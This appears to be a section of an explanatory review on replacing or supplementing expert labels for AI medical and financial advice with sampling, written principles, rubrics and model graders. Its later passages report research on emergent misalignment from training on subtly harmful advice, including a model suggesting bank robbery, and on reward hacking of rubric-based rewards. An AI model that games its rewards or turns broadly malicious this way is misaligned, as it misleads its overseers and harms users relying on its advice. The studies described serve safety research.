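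Using several models helps most when their mistakes are unrelated. If two models each miss 10% of harmful answers, both will miss only 1% when the misses are independent, but 10% when they miss the same answers, in which case the second model adds nothing. Ye and colleagues used five runs of one model and acknowledge that a misreading of a scoring rule could affect all of them. In 13 of the 50 items that physicians calculated, the physician's result differed from the answer the runs had agreed on. In Jung and colleagues' system, the small model was trained on GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o misunderstood a myth, the small model could confidently repeat the mistake, and GPT-4o would be unlikely to correct it in the cases passed back to it.

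Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers about ibuprofen, of which 300 are harmful (the numbers are invented). Two models grade every answer and disagree on 1,000. Pharmacists review those at $15 each and find 100 harmful ones. Both models pass the other 9,000 with high confidence, including the remaining 200 harmful answers, which don't ask whether the user takes water tablets, because neither model takes water tablets into account.

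The review costs $15,000 instead of $150,000, but it catches only a third of the harmful answers, and the developer might believe it has caught them all. Hiring more pharmacists to recheck the 1,000 disputed answers would not find the rest, and neither would adding a third model with the same gap.

The developer can address this by having pharmacists also read a random sample of the agreed cases. Reading 300 of the 9,000 would cost $4,500 and should turn up six or seven harmful answers, with about a one in 1,000 chance of finding none. The developer can then estimate that about 2% of the agreed answers are harmful. The pharmacists will also probably notice that the same question is missing each time, so the developer can search for every answer with that fault. A rarer fault is much harder to find. If it affected only nine of the 9,000 answers, a sample of 300 would have about a 26% chance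 of including at least one.

Jung and colleagues did check a random sample, but the check gives limited reassurance. Two of the researchers, not the clinical experts, labelled 100 videos, and their agreement before discussion was only moderate. Most of the videos had nothing to do with the myths. Only one video supported one of the myths, so the sample provides little evidence of how often the system misses videos supporting that myth.

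The experts who read the sample should not see the models' verdicts before giving their own. Lee and Kim showed experts the models' reasons and confidence when building their English dataset, and noticed that involving experts made less difference there than in the Korean data, which experts had labelled unaided. They suggest that working together helped to align the standards of experts and models, but automation bias, where experts defer to the models, could produce the same pattern.

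### Mixing cheaper and more expensive experts

A developer can also save money by using expensive experts only for the questions that need them. Wu and colleagues tested this with one doctor and four PhD researchers, giving each pairing of question and expert its own price. Based on typical salaries, they priced a label at $0.50 from the doctor, $0.20 from the senior researcher and $0.10 from each of the three junior researchers. A budget of $100 could buy 200 labels from the doctor or 1,000 from the junior researchers.

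The system first estimates which questions each expert can answer. It assumes that experts can answer questions drawn from their own publications, but it doesn't rule them out for questions from other people's papers, since a cancer researcher may know a good deal about sepsis. It then chooses questions and experts together, favouring choices that improve the model most per dollar and avoiding questions that overlap.

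The researchers trained a model on the experts' answers and tested it on biomedical questions it couldn't answer before. GPT-4-Turbo judged how often the new answers captured the main point of a reference answer. The full system scored 15.2%. The strongest alternative, which used a different method to choose questions and sent each one to the best-matched expert, scored 12.5%. That alternative scored 11.4% when it always used the cheapest expert and 9.2% when it assigned experts at random.

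This supports matching the expert to the question, but the gains are small and the trained model still failed on about 85% of questions. The prices were simulated, since the experts did the work in their normal paid hours. At $130 an hour, a real $100 would buy about 46 minutes of a doctor's time. The questions came from research on sepsis and cancer, and no expert judged the final answers. Wu and colleagues suggest the method might be useful in finance, but they did not test it there.

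Suppose a pharmacist charges $30 for a set of judgements on patient advice and a kidney specialist charges $150. Sending four-fifths of the sets to the pharmacist would reduce the average cost from $150 to $54. But the system has to identify the difficult fifth that needs the specialist. If it sends a question about advanced kidney disease to someone who doesn't know the subject, the developer may get a wrong label with nothing to mark it as doubtful.

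### More labels or better ones

A developer with a fixed budget can buy a few careful labels or many unreliable ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off on yes/no language tasks. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label, produced by a small model, at $0.10. They trained a larger model on the weak labels and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mixture at each budget.

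| Budget | Share of labels that should be weak | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a small budget, a developer can't afford enough correct labels to train the model, so it does best to buy only weak ones. With a medium budget, it does best to buy both, because the model can learn the general task from weak labels and improve further with correct ones. Even when 90% of the labels are weak, about half of the money goes on correct ones, because weak labels are so much cheaper. With a large budget, the developer has no reason to buy weak labels.

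The researchers also tried buying correct labels for the examples the model was least certain about after training on weak labels. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, but it made no difference at the two larger budgets. Adding two worked examples to each question helped more at $65, raising accuracy from 70% to 75%.

Model size may change the best mixture. Mallen and Belrose found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a set of exam questions after training on about ten correct labels, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepted. They found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying for it, but they caution that the model's earlier training may have made this test unusually easy. If the pattern holds for today's larger models, a modest number of careful judgements from doctors or advisers could be worth more than a large collection of cheap ones. This applies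 mainly where the model already has the knowledge and needs to learn how to use it, because a few labels won't teach it a drug guideline published last month.

An assistant that is right 99% of the time still gives 100 wrong answers in every 10,000, so medical advice needs higher accuracy than that. Mallen and Belrose did not study accuracy above 99% because their test questions were not reliable enough to measure it. They say that correct labels might matter more at that level, because such labels settle unusual cases, or less, if the model already understands the task well. Weak labels are also a poor basis for a final test. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect assistant will appear to fail on 10% of the questions, and the developer won't be able to distinguish it from one that really does harm.

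## Can written principles replace expert labels in training?

A developer can pay experts to write down the standard they apply and have a model apply it, instead of paying them to label answers one by one. For example, a pharmacist could write an instruction that when someone asks about ibuprofen, the assistant should ask what other medicines they take. A model would then mark down every draft that fails to ask. The instruction costs the same to write however many answers the model grades.

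### From a principle to a trained model

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude assistants, introduced principle-based training in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful answers. The model drafted an answer, criticised the draft using one of the written principles in a constitution, and revised it. It repeated the critique and revision several times, with a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers then trained a model to imitate the final revisions.

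That model wrote two answers to each request, and a grader chose the one that better followed a principle. The researchers used many such choices to train a preference model to score answers. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The table takes two advice questions through the same steps, with invented answers.

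| Step | Ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets | Moving a pension into cash |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Find out what else the person takes before advising on a medicine | Find out the client's circumstances before recommending an investment |
| Draft | Says ibuprofen is safe with most blood-pressure tablets | Says cash will protect the client if the market falls |
| Critique | The draft never asks which tablets the person takes | The draft never asks when the client will need the money |
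| Revision | Asks for the names of the tablets and suggests checking with a pharmacist first | Asks about age, debts and other income, and mentions inflation |
| Comparison | The grader prefers an answer that asks about tablets to one that reassures | The grader prefers an answer that asks about plans to one that recommends cash |
| Training | The assistant asks about other medicines more often | The assistant asks about circumstances more often |

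Once someone has written the principle, no pharmacist or financial adviser has to label either example. Training on human preferences typically takes tens of thousands of labels. Bai and colleagues replaced the human labels for harm with about ten principles and a few worked examples, but kept those for helpfulness. They chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and recommended that a wider group rewrite them and adapt them to each intended use.

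Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels about harm. But most adults can see what is wrong with explaining how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, which is one of the paper's example requests. They are much less likely to notice when an assistant answers a question about ibuprofen without asking whether the user takes water tablets.

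### What an AI label costs

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A Google model estimated the probability that each of two candidate answers was the better one. The order of the answers could influence its choice, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

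AI labels worked about as well as human labels for training the assistant to be helpful in conversation. Human evaluators preferred the assistant to an earlier version 63% of the time when it was trained on AI labels and 64% of the time when it was trained on human labels. They judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, compared with 76% after training on human labels.

The researchers estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, not counting set-up costs or experts. At $15, a pharmacist's judgement costs 250 times as much as the AI label. However, the tasks were summarising Reddit posts and general conversation, judged by ordinary annotators' preferences. The experiment therefore supports replacing ordinary annotators with a model, but it didn't test whether a model can replace a pharmacist.

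*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that human feedback estimates the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B for a given question, while AI feedback estimates the probability that a model would. If the two probabilities differ, training can pass the model's bias on to the assistant. Collecting more AI labels won't help, because they only measure the model's preference more precisely.

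*HRLAIF* (2024) found that AI labels were significantly less accurate on problem-solving questions than on open ones, but that labelling in several stages made them more accurate on multiple-choice and mathematical problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as the review, recommends trying AI feedback first but expects larger projects to add human feedback later.

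### Principles govern conduct but do not supply facts

Written principles can instruct an assistant to ask for missing information, admit uncertainty and refer people to a professional. They don't supply the medical and financial facts it needs, such as the danger of combining an NSAID, a diuretic and an ACE inhibitor, the right dose of a drug, or the tax a saver will owe on a withdrawal. If the model that criticises a draft hasn't learned these facts either, it will approve a polite, cautious answer that gives the wrong dose.

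Like a small set of expert labels, a principle helps most when the assistant already has the knowledge but doesn't use it. If the assistant knows that two drugs interact but fails to mention it, "consider interactions with other medicines" may be enough. Such principles are more likely to work as models learn more medicine. A principle can also prompt the assistant to look up a new guideline or tax threshold, but the assistant must then find the right source and read it correctly.

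Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems*, measured how much general criteria leave out. They took 254 conversations from HealthBench and compared the physicians' criteria with three substitutes. A generic rubric, with broad headings such as accuracy and completeness, covered 4% of what the physicians had asked for. A rubric that GPT-4o wrote for each question covered 41%. The researchers' own system, which first searched trusted medical sites and broke the results into separate facts, covered 50%. (A model judged whether each criterion was covered, so these figures are approximate.)

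The researchers also made pairs of answers that were identical except for one critical clinical fact, which was wrong in one of them. They asked GPT-4.1 to score both.

| Rubric given to the grader | Correct answer scored higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 78.7% |
| Generic | 27.8% | 70.4% |
| Written by GPT-4o for the question | 30.4% | 68.6% |
| Based on retrieved medical evidence | 38.2% | 61.8% |

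Specific facts in the rubric helped, but even with the best rubric, the grader did not score the correct answer higher in most pairs. If a developer used those scores for training, a reply with a dangerous error would often get the same reward as a correct one. The grader, GPT-4.1, is not a current model, and a newer one might do better with the same rubrics.

### Writing the facts into a rubric

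Experts can supply the missing facts by writing a rubric for each question. A model grader then uses the rubric to reward the assistant's answers during training.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this at Scale AI. They trained a small model on about 20,000 medical questions, each with a rubric of seven or eight criteria on average. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. In one version, the grader checked each criterion separately and the reward was:

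*Reward = total weight of the criteria the answer meets ÷ total weight of all the criteria*

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which are errors the answer should avoid, had a weight of 0.9.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood). A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents as the full correction, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric contains both the formula and the 150 figure, so grading doesn't require knowing either beforehand.

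This rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that recommended three times the safe dose but met every other criterion would lose only 1 of the 5.3 and earn 81% of the full reward. A developer could prevent this by giving no reward for an unsafe dose, like the compliance gate in *ShiJianBench*. In the version that worked best, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten. That grader may penalize a wrong dose more severely than the weights do, but it isn't required to.

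That version scored up to a relative 31% higher on HealthBench than the same model trained with a grader that had no rubric. Using one generic rubric for every question worked less well than using question-specific rubrics. The researchers then trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on another 1,000 to see how much the experts' contribution mattered.

| What the grader used in training | Score |
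|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last two rows suggest that physicians don't have to write the rubric themselves if a model can extract the criteria from a good answer. In another comparison, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote with no reference answer led to a score of 34.2%, almost the same as the physicians' rubrics, which weakens Gunjal and colleagues' conclusion that expert guidance is crucial. Differences of about a point may be noise, since similar rubrics written by one model led to scores of 35.9% in one table and 37.2% in another. GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and the main tests, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini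 scores highly.

Experts may be more useful for anticipating the most serious errors. Removing the pitfall criteria from the model-written rubrics made no difference to the score. The researchers suggest that models are bad at predicting which serious mistakes an assistant will make, and that predicting them often takes human intuition and expertise. A pharmacist who has seen patients with kidney injury might add "does not reassure the user before asking about water tablets", which a model might not think of.

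Rubrics also tend to reward what an answer includes more than what it leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that learn to score well without doing what the rubric was meant to encourage. In its own rubrics, 90% of the criteria reward including something and 9% reward leaving something out. The paper's findings also held in HealthBench, where the figures are 76% and 22.5%, but the effects were smaller. When a rubric mostly lists things to include, an assistant can score higher by writing longer answers and lose few points for a harmful sentence it adds in the process.

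### How much expert labour is left

Writing the rubrics is still expensive. If a doctor takes half an hour to write one at $150 an hour, rubrics for the 20,166 questions in Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset would cost about $1.5 million. Having experts judge 16 answers to each question at $15 per answer would cost about $4.8 million, and the developer would have to pay again for every further round of training, whereas the rubrics can be reused without more expert time.

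Other developers can also reuse the rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 of the HealthBench conversations to train models of four sizes and the other 1,000 to evaluate them. No physician had to write new criteria. But training on HealthBench makes it less useful as an independent test, because a model may learn what the physicians usually ask for, and the held-out conversations come from the same collection.

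A rubric also covers only the question it was written for. Users will ask about other drugs and circumstances, and the developer has to hope the assistant applies what it has learned to them. When guidelines change, an out-of-date rubric will reward the same wrong answer every time. This problem is worse for tax and pension questions, because the rules differ between countries and governments change them often. Gunjal and colleagues tested medicine and science but not finance, so there is no comparable evidence that rubric rewards improve advice to savers.

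### A constitution for financial questions

The closest financial example uses principles instead of rubrics. Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, proposes REGLLM, a system for testing and training AI agents that answer questions about financial regulation. Its constitution has 16 principles based on the FCA's handbook. They cover financial ethics, regulatory compliance, professional responsibility and ethical AI. (Putting the client first appears in two of these groups.)

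Most of the principles are about conduct, such as managing conflicts of interest, admitting uncertainty and referring clients to specialists. The facts come from the handbook itself, which the agent can search. It can then cite a rule, answer the question or escalate. Sarkar scores what it does with this formula, in slightly simplified notation:

*R = aV + bC − λG*

*V* is the average of four checks: whether the cited rules exist, whether the answer shares enough words with them, whether it has the required format, and whether the agent was right to answer or escalate. *C* is a judge's score for how well the answer follows a sample of the principles. A "yes" counts as 1, a "partial" as 0.6 and a "no" as 0.3, so an answer that breaks every principle in the sample still gets 30% of this part of the reward. *G* is 1 if the agent breaks a hard rule and 0 otherwise. The developer sets the weights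 *a*, *b* and *λ*.

Suppose a client asks whether to move a pension into cash, and the agent says yes. It cites a real suitability rule, repeats some of the rule's wording and uses the right format. If the task is labelled as one the agent should answer, the response gets full marks for *V*, even if the client is 35 and will lose decades of growth. Only the judge, applying the suitability principle, might mark the response down, and it would need the client's age to do so.

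The escalation labels are the most original part of the system. Each task has a label for whether the agent should escalate it, so a program can check the decision and a developer can reward it in training. Sarkar generated these labels from templates without an expert, but in a real system qualified people would have to supply them. Five kinds of request require escalation, including requests for a guarantee, a legal opinion or help with structuring taxes. These are easier to recognise than an ordinary pension question in which the client's debts change the answer.

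Sarkar's experiments were very small, with 12 tasks and a simple agent that didn't use a trained language model. After Sarkar added a supervisor program that blocks answers without a citation and forces the agent to escalate cases to a human, the share of unsafe actions fell from 33% to 8%, or from four tasks to one. The agent escalated two-thirds of the cases that needed a human, up from none.

Sarkar then tested a small language model on eight tasks, in two runs with the same code, tasks and settings, except that the second used 20 training examples instead of 10. Before any extra training, the model escalated 100% of the cases that needed it in the first run and 50% in the second. Training it to give better answers appeared to halve that rate in the first run and double it in the second. Further training, meant to teach the model when to escalate, had no measurable effect.

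Only about two of the eight tasks were supposed to need escalation, so a change of 50 percentage points may be a single task. Sarkar suggests that small differences in software or hardware caused the discrepancy, and presents it as a warning against drawing conclusions from such small trials. The supervisor program never intervened in either run, because the model cited a rule every time it answered and the program did not check whether the rule supported the answer.

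REGLLM shows how a developer could turn a regulator's principles into a reward, but it doesn't establish that the reward makes financial advice safer. A useful trial of its effect on safety would need expert labels, many more tasks and repeated runs.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two graders can also read the same vague principle differently. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tried to solve this problem at Cisco, a technology company, by making the definitions much longer. They tested the longer definitions on three categories of harmful content: harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Their constitution for harassment runs to more than 300 lines, with decision rules, exceptions and worked examples.

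Six models labelled 1,200 real ChatGPT conversations per category, once using a one-paragraph definition and once using the full constitution. Disagreement fell most between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 on whether a user intended harassment, from 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with the definition to 0.4 with the constitution, a factor of 57. Most other reductions were much smaller, and the factor of 57 is imprecise because it is based on so few disagreements.

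The models also followed the long document more consistently than people did. In a separate test on non-violent crime, three human annotators disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 cases, while three models disagreed on 84. Berlin and Swanda argue that people can't keep hundreds of lines of rules in mind and fall back on intuition. A detailed constitution could therefore help with rules of conduct, such as what counts as promising a guaranteed return. The study covered only content moderation, so this remains untested for medical and financial advice.

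Agreement between graders is weaker evidence that a label is correct when the label depends on facts. A company that moderates content can define harassment, and a label that follows its definition is correct by that definition. A label on advice about ibuprofen also has to match what the drug does to the kidneys. If the constitution said that ibuprofen was safe with any combination of blood-pressure tablets, six models could apply it perfectly and all give the wrong label.

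A developer that sends experts only disputed cases can miss a mistake in a shared constitution, because the constitution removes most of the disagreement and so most of the expert review. Someone with medical or financial knowledge still has to check the document itself.

Disagreement can still show where the constitution is unclear. Berlin and Swanda's system traces each dispute to a passage and drafts a correction for a person to review. A pharmacist could use the same process to clarify a rule once instead of settling every case it affects. But many of the remaining disputes in their study were ambiguous because more than one rule applied, and reviewers could settle them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

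### When the training advice is bad

If a model supplies the labels and no expert checks them, bad advice may get into the training data and teach the assistant to repeat it. Bad training data can also affect answers on other subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

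Turner and others (2025) then did this with advice. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses their data, GPT-4o wrote ordinary requests and subtly harmful replies about medicine, finance and extreme sports. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses 6,000 financial questions paired with similar replies, which tell people to put emergency savings into volatile assets or borrow money to speculate. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner's team found a fairly small model could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time.

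Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health and personal finance. Wrong answers in any field made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are also harder for a non-expert to remove.

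The researchers then mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers to find out how much bad data causes misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers (1,500 out of 6,000) were wrong. For insecure code, it took 75%. When only 5% of the health answers were wrong, the model still passed the behavioural tests, but an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" became more active. They warn that 25% is not a safe limit, because other researchers have altered models' behaviour with much less bad data. They did not publish a similar threshold for financial advice.

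Reinforcement learning had the same effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers, which matters because principle-based training relies on a grader. But the researchers had told that grader to reward inaccuracy. Overlooking water tablets is a much narrower mistake, and the study doesn't show that a grader that did so would make an assistant malicious.

Ordinary training data can also suppress the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on half bad advice and half general conversation. Only one, trained on risky financial advice, became clearly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. The other five, including both trained on bad medical advice, showed almost no broad misalignment. The share of bad data a developer can tolerate therefore seems to depend on the model and the rest of the training data.

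Wang and colleagues also found that only about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the broad misalignment caused by insecure code, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Good advice in one field may therefore stop the broad misbehaviour without correcting the original fault.

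The researchers recommend that developers focus on checking the data used near the end of training. For medical advice, a pharmacist could review a random sample of 300 training answers, which would be enough to reveal errors as common as those in these experiments. The pharmacist would expect to find 75 bad answers if a quarter of the data were wrong, or 15 if 5% were, but could miss much rarer errors.

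## Can another AI model grade advice as well as an expert?

A model grader receives a question, the assistant's answer and a standard to judge it by, which may be a rubric, a reference answer or both. It returns a verdict in a fixed format so a program can add up the verdicts. For the ibuprofen question, the rubric might contain the criterion "asks which blood-pressure tablets the person takes", and the grader would return "met" or "not met" for each criterion.

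To test a grader, researchers ask experts to judge the same answers without seeing its verdicts, then count how often the experts' verdicts match the grader's. The result depends heavily on how they count matches.

### Agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. It is misleading when nearly all the answers should get the same verdict. Suppose a pharmacist judges 1,000 answers and finds 950 safe and 50 harmful. A grader that calls every answer safe agrees with the pharmacist 95% of the time but finds none of the harmful ones.

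Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-rater agreement, allows for the matches that chance would produce:

*Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. Here the pharmacist gives the verdict "safe" 95% of the time and the grader gives it 100% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0, or 95%. The observed agreement is also 95%, so kappa is zero.

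Suppose a better grader finds 40 of the 50 harmful answers and wrongly flags 40 safe ones. It also disagrees with the pharmacist on 50 answers, so its percentage agreement is still 95%, but its kappa is 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Kappa can also be misleading, because it tends to fall when one verdict is rare. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, the physicians agreed on 89% of the answers from a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, and on 83% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. But kappa was slightly lower for the small model (0.62 compared with 0.66), because about 86% of its answers were wrong and the physicians would often have agreed by chance.

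### How well experts agree

A grader can hardly be expected to match experts better than they match one another. In the German study, whose test set is called MedQADE, two physicians gave the same verdict on an answer 84% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.61. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were, scoring 0.21 on a scale similar to kappa.

The figure for finance is almost the same. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts judge whether answers met the criteria in PRBench's rubrics, and the experts' kappa was 0.589. The test covered 101 tasks from finance and law together, so agreement on finance alone may be higher or lower. The people writing the criteria were told to use objective yes/no statements on which most readers would agree, so one might have expected higher agreement.

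Experts agree least on some of the judgements that matter most for safety. When physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study rated whole answers, their agreement on whether an answer communicated risks was only 0.24. A developer can't use ratings that inconsistent to check whether a grader spots missing warnings, and would first have to ask the experts a more precise question.

### Matching a known answer

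AI graders do well when they are given the right answer. In MedQADE, nine models graded the same answers as the physicians did, using the same written criteria and reference answers. The table shows how well four of them matched the physicians' majority verdict on the 200 questions that all ten physicians rated.

| Rater | Agreement with the majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One physician, compared with the other nine | 88.3% | 0.71 |
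| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 84.5% | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.0% | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.2% | 0.33 |

A grader should be compared against 0.71 rather than the 0.61 between pairs of physicians, because a majority verdict evens out individual quirks. By that standard, Gemini 3 Flash was about as close to the physicians as another physician would be. But the test had only 200 questions, so Gemini 3 Flash's true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.75. The graders also used little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the results may underestimate what these models can do.

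The bigger limitation is that the questions come from flashcards for a German medical exam, and each answer is a missing word or short term, such as the name of the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Advice about ibuprofen is much harder to grade, and the study explicitly makes no claim about clinical safety.

The best graders were also less cautious than the physicians. Raters could decline to judge an answer if they lacked the expertise. The typical physician declined about 3% of the time on the easiest questions and 14% on the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never declined. A developer who sent experts only the answers that either model declined to judge would have sent them none.

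*Who Judges the Judge?* (Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on open-ended French medical questions. Five models each answered 100 questions, and a physician judged whether each answer was medically equivalent to a reference answer, accepting 150 of the 500. The counts and kappas below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted (of 350) | Right answers rejected (of 150) | Agreement | Kappa |
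|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary grader that rejects everything | 0 | 150 | 70% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15 | 102 | 77% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35 | 84 | 76% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 46 | 66 | 78% | 0.45 |
| MedGemma 27B | 99 | 42 | 72% | 0.39 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 262 | 3 | 47% | 0.15 |

GPT-5.1 agreed with the physician on 77% of the answers, but a developer could get 70% agreement by rejecting every answer. GPT-5.1 and MedGemma, a Google model adapted to medicine, have similar kappas but make opposite mistakes. GPT-5.1 accepted only 4% of the wrong answers, while MedGemma accepted 28%, so GPT-5.1 would be the safer filter. But a developer who used GPT-5.1 to measure accuracy would conclude that 13% of the answers were right, when the physician accepted 30%.

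Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, was so lenient that it accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers. Training it on a small set of expert labels made it much stricter. One physician supplied nearly all the verdicts in this study. A second clinician judged ten of the answers and agreed with the physician on nine.

### Checking an answer against a rubric

Medical advice rarely has a single reference answer, so HealthBench and PRBench use rubrics. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians more closely than any other grader in HealthBench's own comparison. Akyürek and colleagues say that graders agreed with experts, and experts with each other, more in PRBench than in HealthBench. They base this on macro F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria even if one kind is rare.

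In PRBench's test, the graders judged answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both OpenAI models from 2025, agreed with the two experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. Their average kappas with the experts were 0.605 and 0.603, compared with 0.589 between the experts. Claude Haiku 4.5's was 0.535. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as their grader because it was cheaper to run.

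These graders can therefore check a written criterion about as consistently as a second expert, but the test doesn't measure whether the rubric contains the right criteria.

Models can also write the rubrics, but even Chen and colleagues' search-based system missed half of the physicians' criteria in HealthBench. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese test set based on clinical records, it covered 32% of the criteria, compared with 29% for rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without searching. The system takes only about 43 seconds per question, so there is a good case for having it write a first draft and a doctor add the missing criteria.

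The doctor's additions matter because, even with these rubrics, the grader usually gave a correct answer the same score as one with a critical error, although it never scored the wrong answer higher.

Models have done less well at applying written guidelines to financial text. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models the guidelines that experts had used to label two financial datasets, one on relations between companies, people and other entities, and the other on statements by the US central bank's interest-rate committee. With a simple prompt, four models matched the experts' labels on 59% to 71.5% of items.

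Asking the models to reason step by step slightly lowered their average accuracy across finance, law and biomedicine. Having three models discuss their labels raised it, although one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its labels even when they were wrong.

Tseng and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones would probably do better. Lee and Kim's newer study of sustainability reports used a different task, so it can't show how much models have improved. Neither study tested models on judging advice to a client.

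### Judging how much harm an answer could do

It is often easier to tell that an answer is wrong than to judge how much the mistake matters. *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human annotators on eight qualities of answers to patients. The models accurately judged grammar and whether an answer reflected scientific consensus, but had trouble judging empathy and the extent of possible harm.

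Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, had more encouraging results with larger models. Panels of two specialists diagnosed 300 South African hospital cases, then scored 330 other diagnoses of the same cases, most of them by AI models, on a five-point scale for patient safety and other qualities. A "jury" of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored the same 330 diagnoses, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

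The jury was generally stricter than the specialists. The researchers counted a severe miss when a panel of specialists had given a diagnosis one or two points for safety and another rater gave it at least three points more. The jury severely missed 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses, compared with 16.7% for further panels of specialists who re-scored some of the diagnoses.

This does not establish that models judge danger better than doctors. The further panels re-scored only 30 diagnoses, and their 16.7% appears to represent one or two misses. The jury also had the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning as a reference, so it was measuring how far a diagnosis departed from an expert's. That is useful for testing, but it requires an expert to work through each case first, which doesn't happen when a user asks a new question about ibuprofen.

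AI graders may also do worse in unfamiliar settings. Rouillard and colleagues cite a study of clinical support in Rwanda in which even the best graders matched experts on only 4 of 11 criteria. The graders did much worse in Kinyarwanda and missed demographic biases that local doctors noticed.

### Faults that an average can hide

Developers often want to use their own model as the grader, but models may favour their own answers. In MedQADE, four of the five models that graded their own answers accepted them 8 to 16 percentage points more often than graders from other model families did. Five of six comparisons between related models also showed favouritism, by 4 to 12 points. A bias of that size could reverse the ranking of two assistants whose real scores differ by five points.

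Some of this may be general leniency, because the calculation doesn't adjust for graders that score every model generously. Rouillard and colleagues did adjust for each grader's overall strictness, and found no clear preference for models from the same company. The estimated effect was at most 0.04 of a point on the five-point scale. The evidence is mixed, but using a grader from another model family is an inexpensive precaution.

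An answer's style can also affect its grade. Belmadani and colleagues found that every grader's performance varied with the model that wrote the answers. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to reject correct answers from a fine-tuned Llama model that wrote concisely, and Qwen3-Next performed best when grading answers from other Qwen models. If a developer makes its assistant more concise, the assistant's score could fall even though its advice is no worse.

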